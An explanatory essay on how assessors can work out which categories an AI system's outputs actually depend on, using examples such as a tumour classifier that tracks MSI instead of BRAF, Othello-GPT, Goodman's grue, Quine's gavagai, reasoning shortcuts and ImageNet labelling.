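# Which categories an AI system's outputs presuppose, and how assessors can tell

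## What it means for outputs to presuppose categories

The categories an AI system's outputs presuppose are the groups of inputs that its responses depend on. A spam filter sorts messages into two groups, and a program for reading scans decides which patients seem to have a disease. Even a chatbot that nobody asked to sort anything treats some inputs as alike, because it gives much the same reply to some questions and quite different replies to others. These categories may differ from the ones the developers labeled. To find out, assessors need to test how outputs vary with inputs and sometimes examine the system's internals. Examining internals is part of interpretability research, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

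A cancer test shows how the labels an AI system gives can differ from the groups it sorts cases into. *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that scores microscope slides of bowel tumours for several genetic changes, including a mutation in the gene BRAF. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. This network is a classifier, which means it gives each input a label from a fixed list, here "mutated" or "wild type" (the ordinary form of the gene). It did reasonably well on 645 tumours from outside the training data, with an AUROC of 0.78 for BRAF. This means a randomly picked mutated tumour had a 78% chance of scoring higher than a randomly picked unmutated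 one, where guessing would give 50%.

A second property, microsatellite instability (MSI), complicates the BRAF score. Tumours with MSI have lost the ability to repair certain copying errors in their DNA, and they tend to look distinctive under the microscope, with sheets of tumour cells and many immune cells among them. They also often have BRAF mutations. Of the 645 tumours, 96 had both properties, 429 had neither, 81 had only MSI and 39 had only the mutation. In the 120 tumours with just one of the two, the BRAF score tended to match the tumour's MSI status rather than its BRAF status. One tumour with MSI and a normal BRAF gene scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for both MSI and BRAF mutation. A high score labelled "BRAF mutated" is therefore closer to a sign that the tumour looks like it has MSI.

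The match is closer, but not exact. Among tumours without MSI, the mutated ones still scored slightly higher than the rest, so the scores seem to partly reflect the mutation itself. A system like this can also appear accurate without detecting the mutation. A rule that ignored the gene and called every MSI tumour BRAF-mutated would classify 525 of the 645 correctly, or 81%.

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) also found dependencies of this sort across several cancers and modelling approaches in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, they analysed more than 8,000 patient samples, and accuracy fell substantially when they looked only within a subgroup, such as tumours that all had MSI.

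### Grouping, rule and names

A category scheme consists of a grouping of inputs, a rule for membership, and names for the groups. In the BRAF example, the grouping divides 645 tumours into 135 and 510. The rule is that a tumour belongs with the 135 if sequencing finds a BRAF mutation that alters the gene's product. The names are "mutated" and "wild type".

The name, the rule and the grouping can vary separately. Renaming the groups 1 and 0 moves no tumour from one group to the other. The rule can also change with hardly any effect on the grouping. For example, the same network scored tumours as "hypermutated", meaning they carry an unusually large number of mutations overall. Counting mutations is a different procedure from checking for MSI, yet the two rules disagree on only 27 of these 645 tumours. And a name can stay the same while the grouping changes, as happened with "BRAF mutated".

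A system's declared scheme is the one its developer states in a label list, annotation rules, documents or a prompt. An assessor, such as an auditor or a hospital considering buying the system, will usually consider other schemes too. A candidate scheme is any scheme the assessor thinks the outputs might presuppose. For the tumour network, "has a BRAF mutation" and "has MSI" are both candidates, but the developer declared only the first, with the BRAF label.

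### The output partition

What an assessor can observe directly is thinner than a category scheme. Write f for the system and f(x) for its output on input x. The output partition is the grouping that puts two inputs x and x′ together exactly when

f(x) = f(x′).

The partition puts every input in exactly one group. It doesn't include the rule for sorting the inputs or the names of the groups, so swapping the two labels throughout leaves it the same.

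The grouping depends on what counts as the output. The tumour network produces a score between 0 and 1, and if the exact score is the output, nearly every slide will form its own group. Gustav and colleagues set a cut-off at 0.5 for yes-or-no decisions, which gives two groups. An assessor has to decide which output to use before comparing anything. A classifier with two labels can show at most two groups, however many finer distinctions the network makes internally.

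Choosing what counts as responding to two inputs "in the same way" is harder for language models. A language model is a network that takes in a sequence of tokens (usually words or pieces of words, though they can be moves in a game) and gives each possible next token a probability. It writes by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the sequence. We could group two sequences together if the model permits the same next tokens after both or, more strictly, if it permits the same continuations of any length. The stricter definition always groups sequences at least as finely, since sequences that share all their continuations also share their next tokens. In practice, both definitions need a probability threshold for "permits", because trained models give almost everything some tiny probability. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024)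 sets a minimum and ignores whatever falls below it.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy world that shows how much finer. A counter sits on a line with five positions, and each move is a token meaning left, stay or right. Moving off either end is illegal, so the position the counter reaches after a sequence of moves determines which moves are legal next.

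| Position | Legal next moves | Is left, left legal? | Is right, right legal? | Legal two-move continuations, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | no | yes | 5 |
| 2 | left, stay, right | no | yes | 8 |
| 3 | left, stay, right | yes | yes | 9 |
| 4 | left, stay, right | yes | no | 8 |
| 5 | left, stay | yes | no | 5 |

Considering only the next move gives three groups: {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}. The middle three are grouped together because every move is allowed from each of them. Considering two moves separates all five positions. Going left twice runs off the end from position 2, and going right twice does so from position 4, but both are possible from position 3. Position 1 stays separate from position 2 because "left, stay" is forbidden from 1 and allowed from 2, and "right, stay" separates 5 from 4 in the same way. Longer lines require longer continuations. With 101 positions,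 an assessor would need to look 50 moves ahead to separate them all.

The general fact behind this is the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which applies to systems with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. If no smaller description of the system could merge two states, then some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation need not be short. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. They show two different boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that distinguishes the boards has four moves, and roughly 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish them.

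In the same game, a good score on next moves can mean little. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one seventh puts every possible game in a single group of its output partition. Yet if the columns are 1,000 discs high, it predicts a valid next move in more than 99% of board states, because columns are rarely full. A predictor that permitted exactly the right next tokens after every possible sequence would also get all the longer continuations right, but this isn't guaranteed for a predictor that is only nearly right.

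### Four different claims

Saying that a system "has" or "works with" a category can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The easiest claim to check is that a scheme is declared, because an assessor only has to read the declaration. The tumour network has a declared category of BRAF-mutated tumours, regardless of how the network behaves.

A bolder claim is that the system behaves as if it held the scheme. This claim is about outputs, and testing it requires inputs on which the candidate schemes give different answers. All the evidence therefore comes from the 120 tumours where BRAF status and MSI disagree. The 525 where they agree can't distinguish the schemes, however many of them the network gets right. The claim includes "as if" because even outputs that follow a scheme perfectly don't show what calculation produced them.

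Assessing the remaining claims requires looking inside the network. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, usually in successive layers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen label from the activations alone. For example, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes at successive depths of a network that processes chest X-rays. They kept the network fixed and trained only the probes to identify particular diseases. If a probe succeeds on images it hasn't seen, the activations encode the category, meaning that something in them predicts it.

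Being able to read a scheme of categories off a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, because activations carry a great deal of information and much of it may not affect the output. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several schemes can be read off the same activations, an ordinary probe can't show which one the model is using.

A category is used in producing the outputs when it is encoded and changing its encoding changes the outputs in the way the category would lead us to expect. To show this, a researcher has to intervene, which means deliberately changing the activations to see how the outputs respond. If a researcher altered the tumour network's activations so that a probe for MSI switched from yes to no, and the BRAF score dropped with everything else about the slide held steady, that would be evidence of use. In practice, the main difficulty is holding everything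 else steady.

The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against assuming that a model uses information just because it encodes it. The review cites Zhang's work on UNI, a general-purpose network for pathology images. UNI's activations predicted which hospital a slide came from with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.948. When Zhang added a step that suppresses this information, the figure fell to 0.579, not far above chance, while the figure for recognising disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. So UNI encoded the hospital, but disease recognition worked almost as well without that information. These results don't show whether the original version relied on the hospital, since a system can rely on a cue it could have done without.

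### Othello-GPT

These distinctions are hard to study in tumours, because nobody knows every property a slide might show. Researchers therefore often use games, where a short program can compute the true state of the game. The standard example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues built and studied in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and black moves first. A legal move places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs are sandwiched in a line between it and another of the player's own discs. The sandwiched discs change colour. Because one move can change the colour of discs some distance away, a list of moves doesn't directly show the position.

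Othello-GPT is a small language model with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. It was trained only on lists of moves. Its inputs don't show the board or the colours of the discs, and it starts with no information about which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Another learned from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, and the researchers kept the rest for testing. Both versions were trained to predict the next move, with no reward for playing well.

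On games it had not seen, the first version's top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for the network before training. Memorization can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that start with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all games, and its error rate was still just 0.02%.

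These outputs could presuppose at least three groupings of games, which nest like the groupings on the line. The finest treats two games as alike only if their move lists match. A coarser one puts together games that have reached the same board with the same player to move, since different orders of play can lead to the same position. The coarsest of the three groups games by their legal next moves, since two different boards can allow exactly the same moves. The declared scheme doesn't show which grouping the outputs presuppose, because it lists 60 squares and has no category for "black disc here" or for anything else about the position. Whether the network encodes the board and whether it uses that encoding are separate questions. Li and colleagues tested the first by training probes to recover the board from the activations, and then tested the second by changing the activations to see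 whether the predicted moves changed to match.

### What depends on the answer

One practical reason these groupings matter is that developers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another, and its groupings may carry over. A model of the five-position line that merged the three middle positions could still give a legal next move every time, but it would be useless for working out how far the counter is from the left end. Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in models of Manhattan taxi rides. The models' next turns were almost always valid, but their route planning broke down when detours were introduced.

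When a fairness check finds a problem, the category causing it may be one that no developer declared. SciTechDaily's *What AI Learned From Cancer Slides Shocked Researchers* describes a Harvard-led study of four pathology models across 20 types of cancer. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. Kun-Hsing Yu, the senior author, attributes the errors to models extracting demographic information from the tissue and then relying on patterns linked to it. The accuracy gaps alone support a claim about how the models behave. Yu's explanation is a stronger claim about what information they use, and a hospital deciding how to repair such a model would want to know whether it is true.

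The explanations that come with a system can also mislead. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* reports on networks that "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. The researchers traced this kind of success to factors such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the refried-bean predictions came with saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A highlighted patch on a knee looks like a medical finding, but here there was none. A map can mislead even when it highlights a sensible place. *Mask of Truth* found that, in photographs of the back of the eye, a network may focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it.

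## Why the same outputs fit several category schemes

The networks that "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer gave answers that fitted two category schemes, one about diet and the other about equipment and clinics. Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits more than one scheme. Sometimes more testing would remove it. In other cases no output the system could give on the task would remove it, and an assessor who doesn't realise this could keep testing indefinitely.

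Testing can show whether the BRAF score for bowel tumours follows BRAF mutation or MSI, because some tumours have only one of the two. If every tumour with MSI also had a BRAF mutation, and vice versa, an assessor could test every tumour in the world without learning which property the score followed.

Let g(x) and h(x) be the outputs that two candidate schemes predict for an input x. Both schemes fit the evidence equally well if g(x) = h(x) for every input tested so far. If g(x) ≠ h(x) for some untested input, testing it can decide between them. But if g(x) = h(x) for every input the task allows, the assessor has to change the task or look inside the system.

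### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman came up with the best-known example of evidence that fits two schemes. Choose some future time t₀. A thing is "grue" if someone observes it before t₀ and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t₀ and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Every one of them is also grue, because t₀ hasn't arrived yet. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, though they disagree about emeralds that miners first dig up after t₀. (No emerald has to change colour. One that someone saw before t₀ can stay green and still count as grue.)

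Goodman wanted to know why we treat "green" as a legitimate basis for prediction and "grue" as a silly one when the evidence for both is the same. He wasn't asking whether we can be sure about future emeralds. Scorzato (2025) explains in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that Goodman accepted David Hume's point that past regularities don't by themselves justify predictions.

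Two category schemes can agree on every item in a test set and differ on later ones, just as they can agree before t₀ and differ after it. Suppose a classifier with two labels agrees with the "BRAF-mutated" scheme on every slide in the test set, and ten more slides are waiting. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label those ten, and each gives a different grouping that fits the test results. Testing one more slide rules out half of the 1,024, and testing all ten leaves one, but by then the hospital has new slides. An assessor can therefore settle a dispute between two particular schemes by testing a case on which they disagree, but can't eliminate every rival by testing alone.

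Many people first object that "grue" is contrived, because its definition has two halves and mentions a time, while "green" just means green. Goodman answered by defining a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before t₀, or green and not observed before t₀.

| | Observed before t₀ | Not observed before t₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t₀, and bleen otherwise". To that person, "green" is the contrived word, because its definition mentions a date. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses this argument and adds that many of our own words may need grue-like definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental in nature. "Weed" seems a fair example, since it groups very different plants by where they grow and whether a gardener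 wants them there.

Another answer is to prefer the simpler theory, but simplicity also depends on vocabulary. Scorzato illustrates this by introducing a new symbol Ξ for a quantity that is zero exactly when all of a theory's assumptions hold. Any theory, however messy, can then be written as one short assumption, Ξ = 0.

Scorzato thinks measurement can rule out the trick. He proposes that a theory must include a list of the quantities assumed to be directly measurable, and that each measurement must have a central value with an unbroken range of error around it. Ξ usually fails this requirement, even though Ξ = 0 is logically equivalent to the original theory. Scientists can then compare theories by the length of each one's shortest formulation that meets the requirement. He offers this as a solution to Goodman's riddle, but acknowledges that no solution has won wide acceptance in the 70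 years since Goodman's book.

### Why counting similarities doesn't help

If resemblance is measured by the number of shared properties, and every possible grouping counts as a property, then green things resemble each other no more than grue things do. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this with a simple counting argument. The result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

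A set of n objects has 2ⁿ possible classes, because each object can be in or out of a class. Any two different objects appear together in 2ⁿ⁻² of those classes, because each of the other n − 2 objects can still be in or out. This count doesn't depend on which two objects we pick, so every pair shares exactly the same number of classes.

With two swans and a duckling, for example, there are eight classes. The two swans share two of them, the class of both swans and the class of all three birds. The first swan and the duckling also share two, the class of that pair and the class of all three. Likewise, any two of the 645 bowel tumours share 2⁶⁴³ classes, whether or not they have the same MSI status.

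Anyone would give "swans" more weight than "this swan and that duckling", and the theorem no longer applies once some properties weigh more than others. But a person or a learning process has to supply those weights, and different weights produce different groupings. With enough weight on stripes, a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse. The theorem shows that a list of objects and their possible classes gives no reason to prefer one grouping until weights are added, even though some groupings are more useful than others. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the duckling and the grue emerald as examples of the same kind of relativity and proves a general theorem that covers both.

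### Gavagai

"Green" and "grue" at least classify some emeralds differently. In 1960 another American philosopher, W. V. Quine, described schemes that fit everything a person says or would ever say.

Quine imagined a linguist trying to learn a language that no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker of the language says "Gavagai". The linguist can then ask "Gavagai?" in other settings and note whether the speaker agrees. If the speaker says yes in front of a brown rabbit and no in front of a white horse, the word doesn't mean "white" or "animal". Quine thought that a linguist could establish in this way, with only the usual risk of error, that "Gavagai" as a whole sentence amounts to "There's a rabbit".

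Quine doubted that a linguist translating an unfamiliar language could find out whether the word "gavagai" applies to rabbits, brief stages in the life of a rabbit, or parts still attached to a rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a rabbit stage and some attached rabbit parts, so a speaker asked "Gavagai?" says yes on the same occasions whichever of these the word applies to. Pointing doesn't help, because a finger that points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and a part of it.

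The linguist could point twice, a minute apart, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before. A yes seems to favour rabbits, since the two stages are different stages. But to ask the question, the linguist has to use some phrase of the local language that means "is the same as", and that translation is a guess too. A linguist who prefers stages can change it to match:

| Translation of "gavagai" | Translation of the linking phrase | Answer when the linguist points at one rabbit twice | Answer when the linguist points at two rabbits |
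|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | "is the same as" | yes | no |
| rabbit stage | "is a stage of the same animal as" | yes | no |

Quine claimed that translators can always make compensating changes like this one, so that two complete translation manuals could fit all of the speakers' actual and possible behaviour and still differ on what the speakers' words refer to. He concluded that there is no fact of the matter about reference. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, calls this the "argument from below". It starts from the claim that switching between such schemes makes no significant difference to which sentences come out true.

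Demichelis (2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies the story to image systems. He describes a classifier that equated snowy landscapes with wolves because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, and a system that added a human arm when asked for a picture of a dumbbell because an arm was holding every dumbbell it had learned from. In his view, such a system is in the linguist's position, and "wolf" may refer to snow for a long time unless something corrects it. The comparison works for the early part of the linguist's job, since a photograph of a wolf on grass would separate "wolf" from "snow", much as the brown rabbit ruled out "white". It doesn't extend to the choice between rabbits and rabbit stages, which no photograph can separate.

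Philosophers have looked for a sentence that would show whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit stage". Jerry Fodor argued that nothing is both a rabbit and a rabbit's ear, whereas a slice of time that includes a rabbit normally includes its ears as well. A speaker who denies that any gavagai is an ear would then seem to be talking about rabbits. But an ear stage is only part of a rabbit stage, as a carburettor is only part of a car, so the speaker's denial is true on both translations.

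A more practical objection is that people who live among rabbits probably have a short word for rabbits and no short word for rabbit stages. Quine agreed that linguists rely on this expectation, and saw nothing wrong with that in practice. But he thought the expectation came from the linguist's assumption that the speakers are like us, rather than from evidence the speakers had provided.

One might also object that behaviour isn't the only evidence. This objection is stronger for neural networks than for people, because a researcher can record and change every activation in a network. It isn't a complete answer, because a researcher can match any network to any algorithm if there are no limits on how activations may correspond to categories. Still, Quine's argument that there is no fact of the matter depends on restricting the evidence to behaviour, and an assessor with access to the network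 doesn't have to accept that restriction.

For many purposes, the difference between rabbits and their stages doesn't matter. A photo classifier, for example, groups the same pictures together under either scheme. The difference matters when another program uses the labels. If a wildlife camera takes 40 pictures of one rabbit and a program adds up the "rabbit" labels, the total of 40 correctly counts stages but overcounts rabbits. The program's counting rule is fixed, so it can't be adjusted to hide the error.

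Quine never produced two complete rival translation manuals, saying that the second would be as large a project as the first. But in small artificial systems, researchers can list and count all the rival schemes.

### Reasoning shortcuts

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) study systems with two parts. A neural network assigns concepts to an input, such as the digits in a pair of pictures. A fixed rule, such as addition, then computes the answer from those concepts. Developers usually train the network only on the final answers, because labelling every concept by hand is expensive. A reasoning shortcut is an incorrect assignment of concepts that still produces the correct answers.

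Their simplest example has two training examples, each a pair of handwritten digits. Pictures of a 4 and a 5 come with the sum 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2 come with the sum 5. Suppose that the network processes each picture separately and always gives the same digit to the same picture. Let a, b, c and d be the digits it assigns to the pictures of 4, 5, 3 and 2. Training requires only that

a + b = 9 and c + d = 5.

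Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0, and six pairs add up to 5. The four pictures therefore have 10 × 6 = 60 readings that get perfect scores, and 59 of them are wrong. One wrong reading takes the 4 for a 5, the 5 for a 4, the 3 for a 1 and the 2 for a 4.

More pictures of the same two sums wouldn't help, even a million of them. Different combinations would:

| Sums in the training data | Readings that fit |
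|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| the same, with 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| the same, with 4 + 4 = 8 and 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The sum 4 + 4 = 8 gives 2a = 8, so a must be 4 and b must be 5. Similarly, 3 + 3 = 6 fixes c at 3 and d at 2. Marconato and colleagues get the same result by including the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 instead. An assessor who saw only the original two sums could not have determined all four values, but two well-chosen additional outputs were enough to do so.

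Their driving example is harder. A car has to stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise it may go. If a network always reported pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, the car would still stop whenever it should. The rule treats the two concepts the same way, so the swap never causes a wrong decision, even if the test data include every combination of pedestrians and lights.

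The network can take other shortcuts besides the swap. The car must stop in three situations: a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, and both together. If nothing limits how the network assigns concepts to whole scenes, it can report each situation as any of the three. This gives 3³ = 27 assignments that never cause a wrong stop or go, one of which is correct. In general, when M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of possible assignments by Mᴹ.

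To expose the swap, Marconato and colleagues put the same network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road.

| What is on the road | Ordinary rule, correct concepts | Ordinary rule, swapped concepts | Emergency rule, correct concepts | Emergency rule, swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | stop | stop | go | stop |
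| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The same network that made no mistakes on the first task sends an ambulance towards a pedestrian on the second. The emergency rule exposes the confusion because it is fixed and treats pedestrians and red lights differently. If developers retrained the rule together with the network, the rule could adapt to the swapped concepts, much as Quine's linguist adjusts "is the same as" to suit rabbit stages. The car would then drive correctly, though the concepts would still have the wrong names.

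Wrong names can cause harm too, as when the car stops for a pedestrian but its explanation cites a red light. An assessor who compared the explanation with the picture would notice the error, but would then be using more output than "stop" or "go".

Checking the concepts directly requires concept labels, which developers often don't have. Marconato and colleagues describe two checks that don't need them. A program called countrss estimates, before any training, how many shortcuts a task allows. Developers can also train several networks to high accuracy and compare the concepts they assign. If the task allows no shortcuts, all networks that answer perfectly must assign the same concepts. Matching concepts don't prove that the task has no shortcuts, because several networks could make the same wrong assignment.

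### Do a learner's biases settle the matter?

A network could learn any of the 60 readings, but some may be much more likely than others. The standard reply to underdetermination relies on this. It holds that every learner has biases that rule out the odd schemes.

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, argued that people and animals have some innate standard of similarity. On this view, we project "green" rather than "grue" because of the kind of creature we are. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle, so it must already treat the ellipse as more like the circle. Without such a standard, Quine argued, everything would seem equally alike, and no animal could form a habit. Natural selection presumably explains why our standard fits the regularities of nature, to the extent that it does. People replace it with better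 standards later in life and in science.

In machine learning, the corresponding idea is inductive bias, whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same training data. It can come from the network's design, the training method or requirements that developers add. Some engineers see little need to go deeper. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) that successful AI has to solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and that this seemed to be one to evade. That may be good advice for someone building a system, but an assessor who wants to know which categories a finished system relies on can't evade the problem.

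Biases rule out many category schemes. A slide classifier that receives no information about dates can't sort slides by whether they were scanned before t₀. A network's design can also remove many shortcuts, as Marconato and colleagues show with a task in which the system looks at two pictures, each of a 0 or a 1, and has to say whether the digits differ. With no limits on the network, 16 assignments give the right answer on all four possible inputs, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network has to process each picture separately and in the same way, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Outputs on that task can't reveal this swap, because two digits differ exactly when their swapped versions differ, but asking the system to add the digits would reveal it.

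The digit sums show the same limit. Marconato and colleagues suggest training a system to reconstruct the pictures from the digits it assigns. This would penalise the reading in which the 5 and the 2 are both labelled 4, because that label wouldn't determine which picture to rebuild. Yet 36 of the 60 readings assign four different digits to the four pictures, and a preference for different digits doesn't distinguish between those 36.

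Quine's evolutionary argument also doesn't carry over well to networks. Natural selection tested our sense of similarity over a very long time in the world we live in, whereas training tests a network's groupings on a particular collection of data. If every wolf in that collection stands in snow, grouping by snow works just as well as grouping by wolf, and may even be simpler for the network. Scorzato's way of ruling out grue relies on directly measurable quantities, which for an image classifier are the brightness and colour of pixels. A patch of white is much easier to describe in those terms than a wolf, so a bias towards simplicity could exclude grue and still favour grouping by snow.

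A scheme that looks as odd to us as grue could also be easy for a network to learn. One example is the rule "diseased if the slide comes from hospital A and contains tumour cells, or if it comes from hospital B and has a bluish tint". No pathologist would apply that rule to new slides. But the UNI network's activations predicted a slide's hospital very accurately, so a classifier built on such a network could use the hospital as well as the tint.

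Some direct evidence suggests that language models have biases closer to ours. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave a variety of models an existing test of how people work out rules built from logical concepts. Across four experiments, the models fitted human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier computational accounts, which assume that people combine basic logical concepts into candidate rules and weigh the rules by probability. This supports the standard reply, at least for logical rules. It is much weaker evidence about how a model groups job applicants or medical complaints, and hardly any evidence about a network that has only processed tissue slides. The experiments also compared behaviour, so a model could give humanlike answers while using different categories.

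Even if a network had exactly our biases, many disputes about its categories would remain open, because the competing schemes are often all ordinary. Doctors use both "has a BRAF mutation" and "has MSI", and drivers use both "pedestrian" and "red light". A bias against grue-like categories gives no reason to choose one of these over the other. An assessor has to measure which of the two a particular model favours, using inputs that fit one category but not the other.

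## Reading the scheme the developer declared

Before an assessor can test whether a network follows BRAF status or MSI, someone has to think of both possibilities. The developer's documents are a good place to start, because they contain the declared scheme and often clues to alternatives. These documents include the label list, the instructions for annotators (the people who label the data) and the dataset's documentation. Many developers also publish a model card, a short document on a model's intended use and test results. For a language model, the prompt may contain categories too.

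| Source | What it usually settles | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Label list | Names and number of classes | The rule for membership, and where to put inputs that fit several classes or none |
| Annotation instructions | The question that annotators answered | Cases that nobody foresaw |
| Dataset documentation | Where the inputs came from and how many there are | Why the developer chose these categories, and how annotators settled disagreements |
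| Model card | Intended use, and the groups used in testing | Whether the outputs depend on those groups |
| Categories in a prompt | Names, sometimes with definitions | How the model applies each name |

The tumour network's label list, for example, doesn't show that a BRAF mutation counts only if it alters the gene's product. It also doesn't cover slides without a tumour, which the network would score anyway.

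Prompts can be just as vague. Suppose a shop asks a language model to sort complaints into "billing", "delivery" and "other". A complaint from a customer who paid extra for fast delivery and got the parcel late could belong in either of the first two groups. The "other" option doesn't help here, because it is for complaints that fit neither.

### What the output layer assumes

The network's design shows part of the declared scheme. A classifier's last layer computes a raw score for each class, and a formula turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1. The two common formulas reflect different assumptions about how the classes are related.

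Softmax makes the classes share a total of 1. If the raw scores are z₁ to zₖ, class i gets

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

One class can gain only if another loses. The formula therefore treats the classes as exclusive (no input belongs to two of them) and exhaustive (every input belongs to one). The alternative is to give each class its own sigmoid,

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ)),

which depends only on that class's score, so the results can all be high or all be low. Take a car's camera network with the classes "pedestrian" and "red light":

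| Raw scores | Natural reading | Softmax | Separate sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | both | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| −3 and −3 | neither | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| 3 and −3 | pedestrian only | 0.998 and 0.002 | 0.95 and 0.05 |

In the first row, exp(3) is about 20.1, so softmax computes 20.1 / (20.1 + 20.1) = 0.5. In the second row, exp(−3) is about 0.05, so softmax computes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5. Adding the same amount to every score never changes a softmax output, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. A car that received only the softmax numbers couldn't tell a pedestrian at a red light from an empty road with no red light.

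Reading the raw scores instead of the probabilities isn't a reliable fix. Softmax training normally penalises only errors in the final probabilities, so it doesn't specifically train two high scores to mean "both". A developer could keep softmax by using four classes (neither, pedestrian only, red light only, both), but ten such properties would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes.

A network with sigmoid outputs has not necessarily learned overlapping categories. If every training picture has just one label, training treats all the other classes as absent, even when their objects are visible. A prompt can impose the same restriction on a language model without any special layer. Demanding exactly one label from a list makes the classes exclusive and exhaustive, and the fixed options can also change the model's answer.

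### ImageNet's single labels

ImageNet was for many years the standard test for image classifiers. Its label list and its annotation instructions amount to different schemes. The usual version has 1,000 classes and one label per picture. Combined with a softmax layer, this implies that every picture belongs to exactly one of those classes.

ImageNet's annotators accepted a picture as "hammer" if it contained a hammer, although the label list suggests that the picture shows a hammer and not a screwdriver. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the dataset's creators took class names from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, and entered them into search engines. The class they searched for became the proposed label. Annotators then looked at a grid of results for one class and selected every picture that contained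 such an object. They were told to ignore clutter, and they didn't know what the other 999 classes were.

To see how much this mattered, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 pictures, ten from each class, and used ten models to suggest possible labels for each picture. Annotators first judged each label on its own, as in the original procedure. For nearly 40% of the pictures, they selected some other label at least as often as ImageNet's. New annotators then saw the most popular labels together, chose one for each object and picked the main object. By their count, 2,156 pictures had objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label.

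In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures that researchers use for testing. They kept the original label wherever their models all agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 pictures to five raters each. The raters could answer yes, no or maybe to up to eight labels at a time. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers discarded the other 3,163 pictures because they ended up with no label, an outcome that a softmax classifier doesn't allow. About 29% of the re-annotated pictures had several objects or belonged to a class with a near-duplicate. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook".

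The study also gives evidence about which categories trained networks follow. Pictures of desktop computers usually show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are also ImageNet classes. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's "desktop computer" label about 30% of the time, yet two leading models matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that recent models exploit biases in the labelling procedure. The pictures that a search for "desktop computer" returns may also have a distinctive composition, in which case the networks were responding to a real feature of the pictures, but one that the class name doesn't describe. An assessor should therefore add "whatever label ImageNet's procedure would give this picture" to the candidate schemes.

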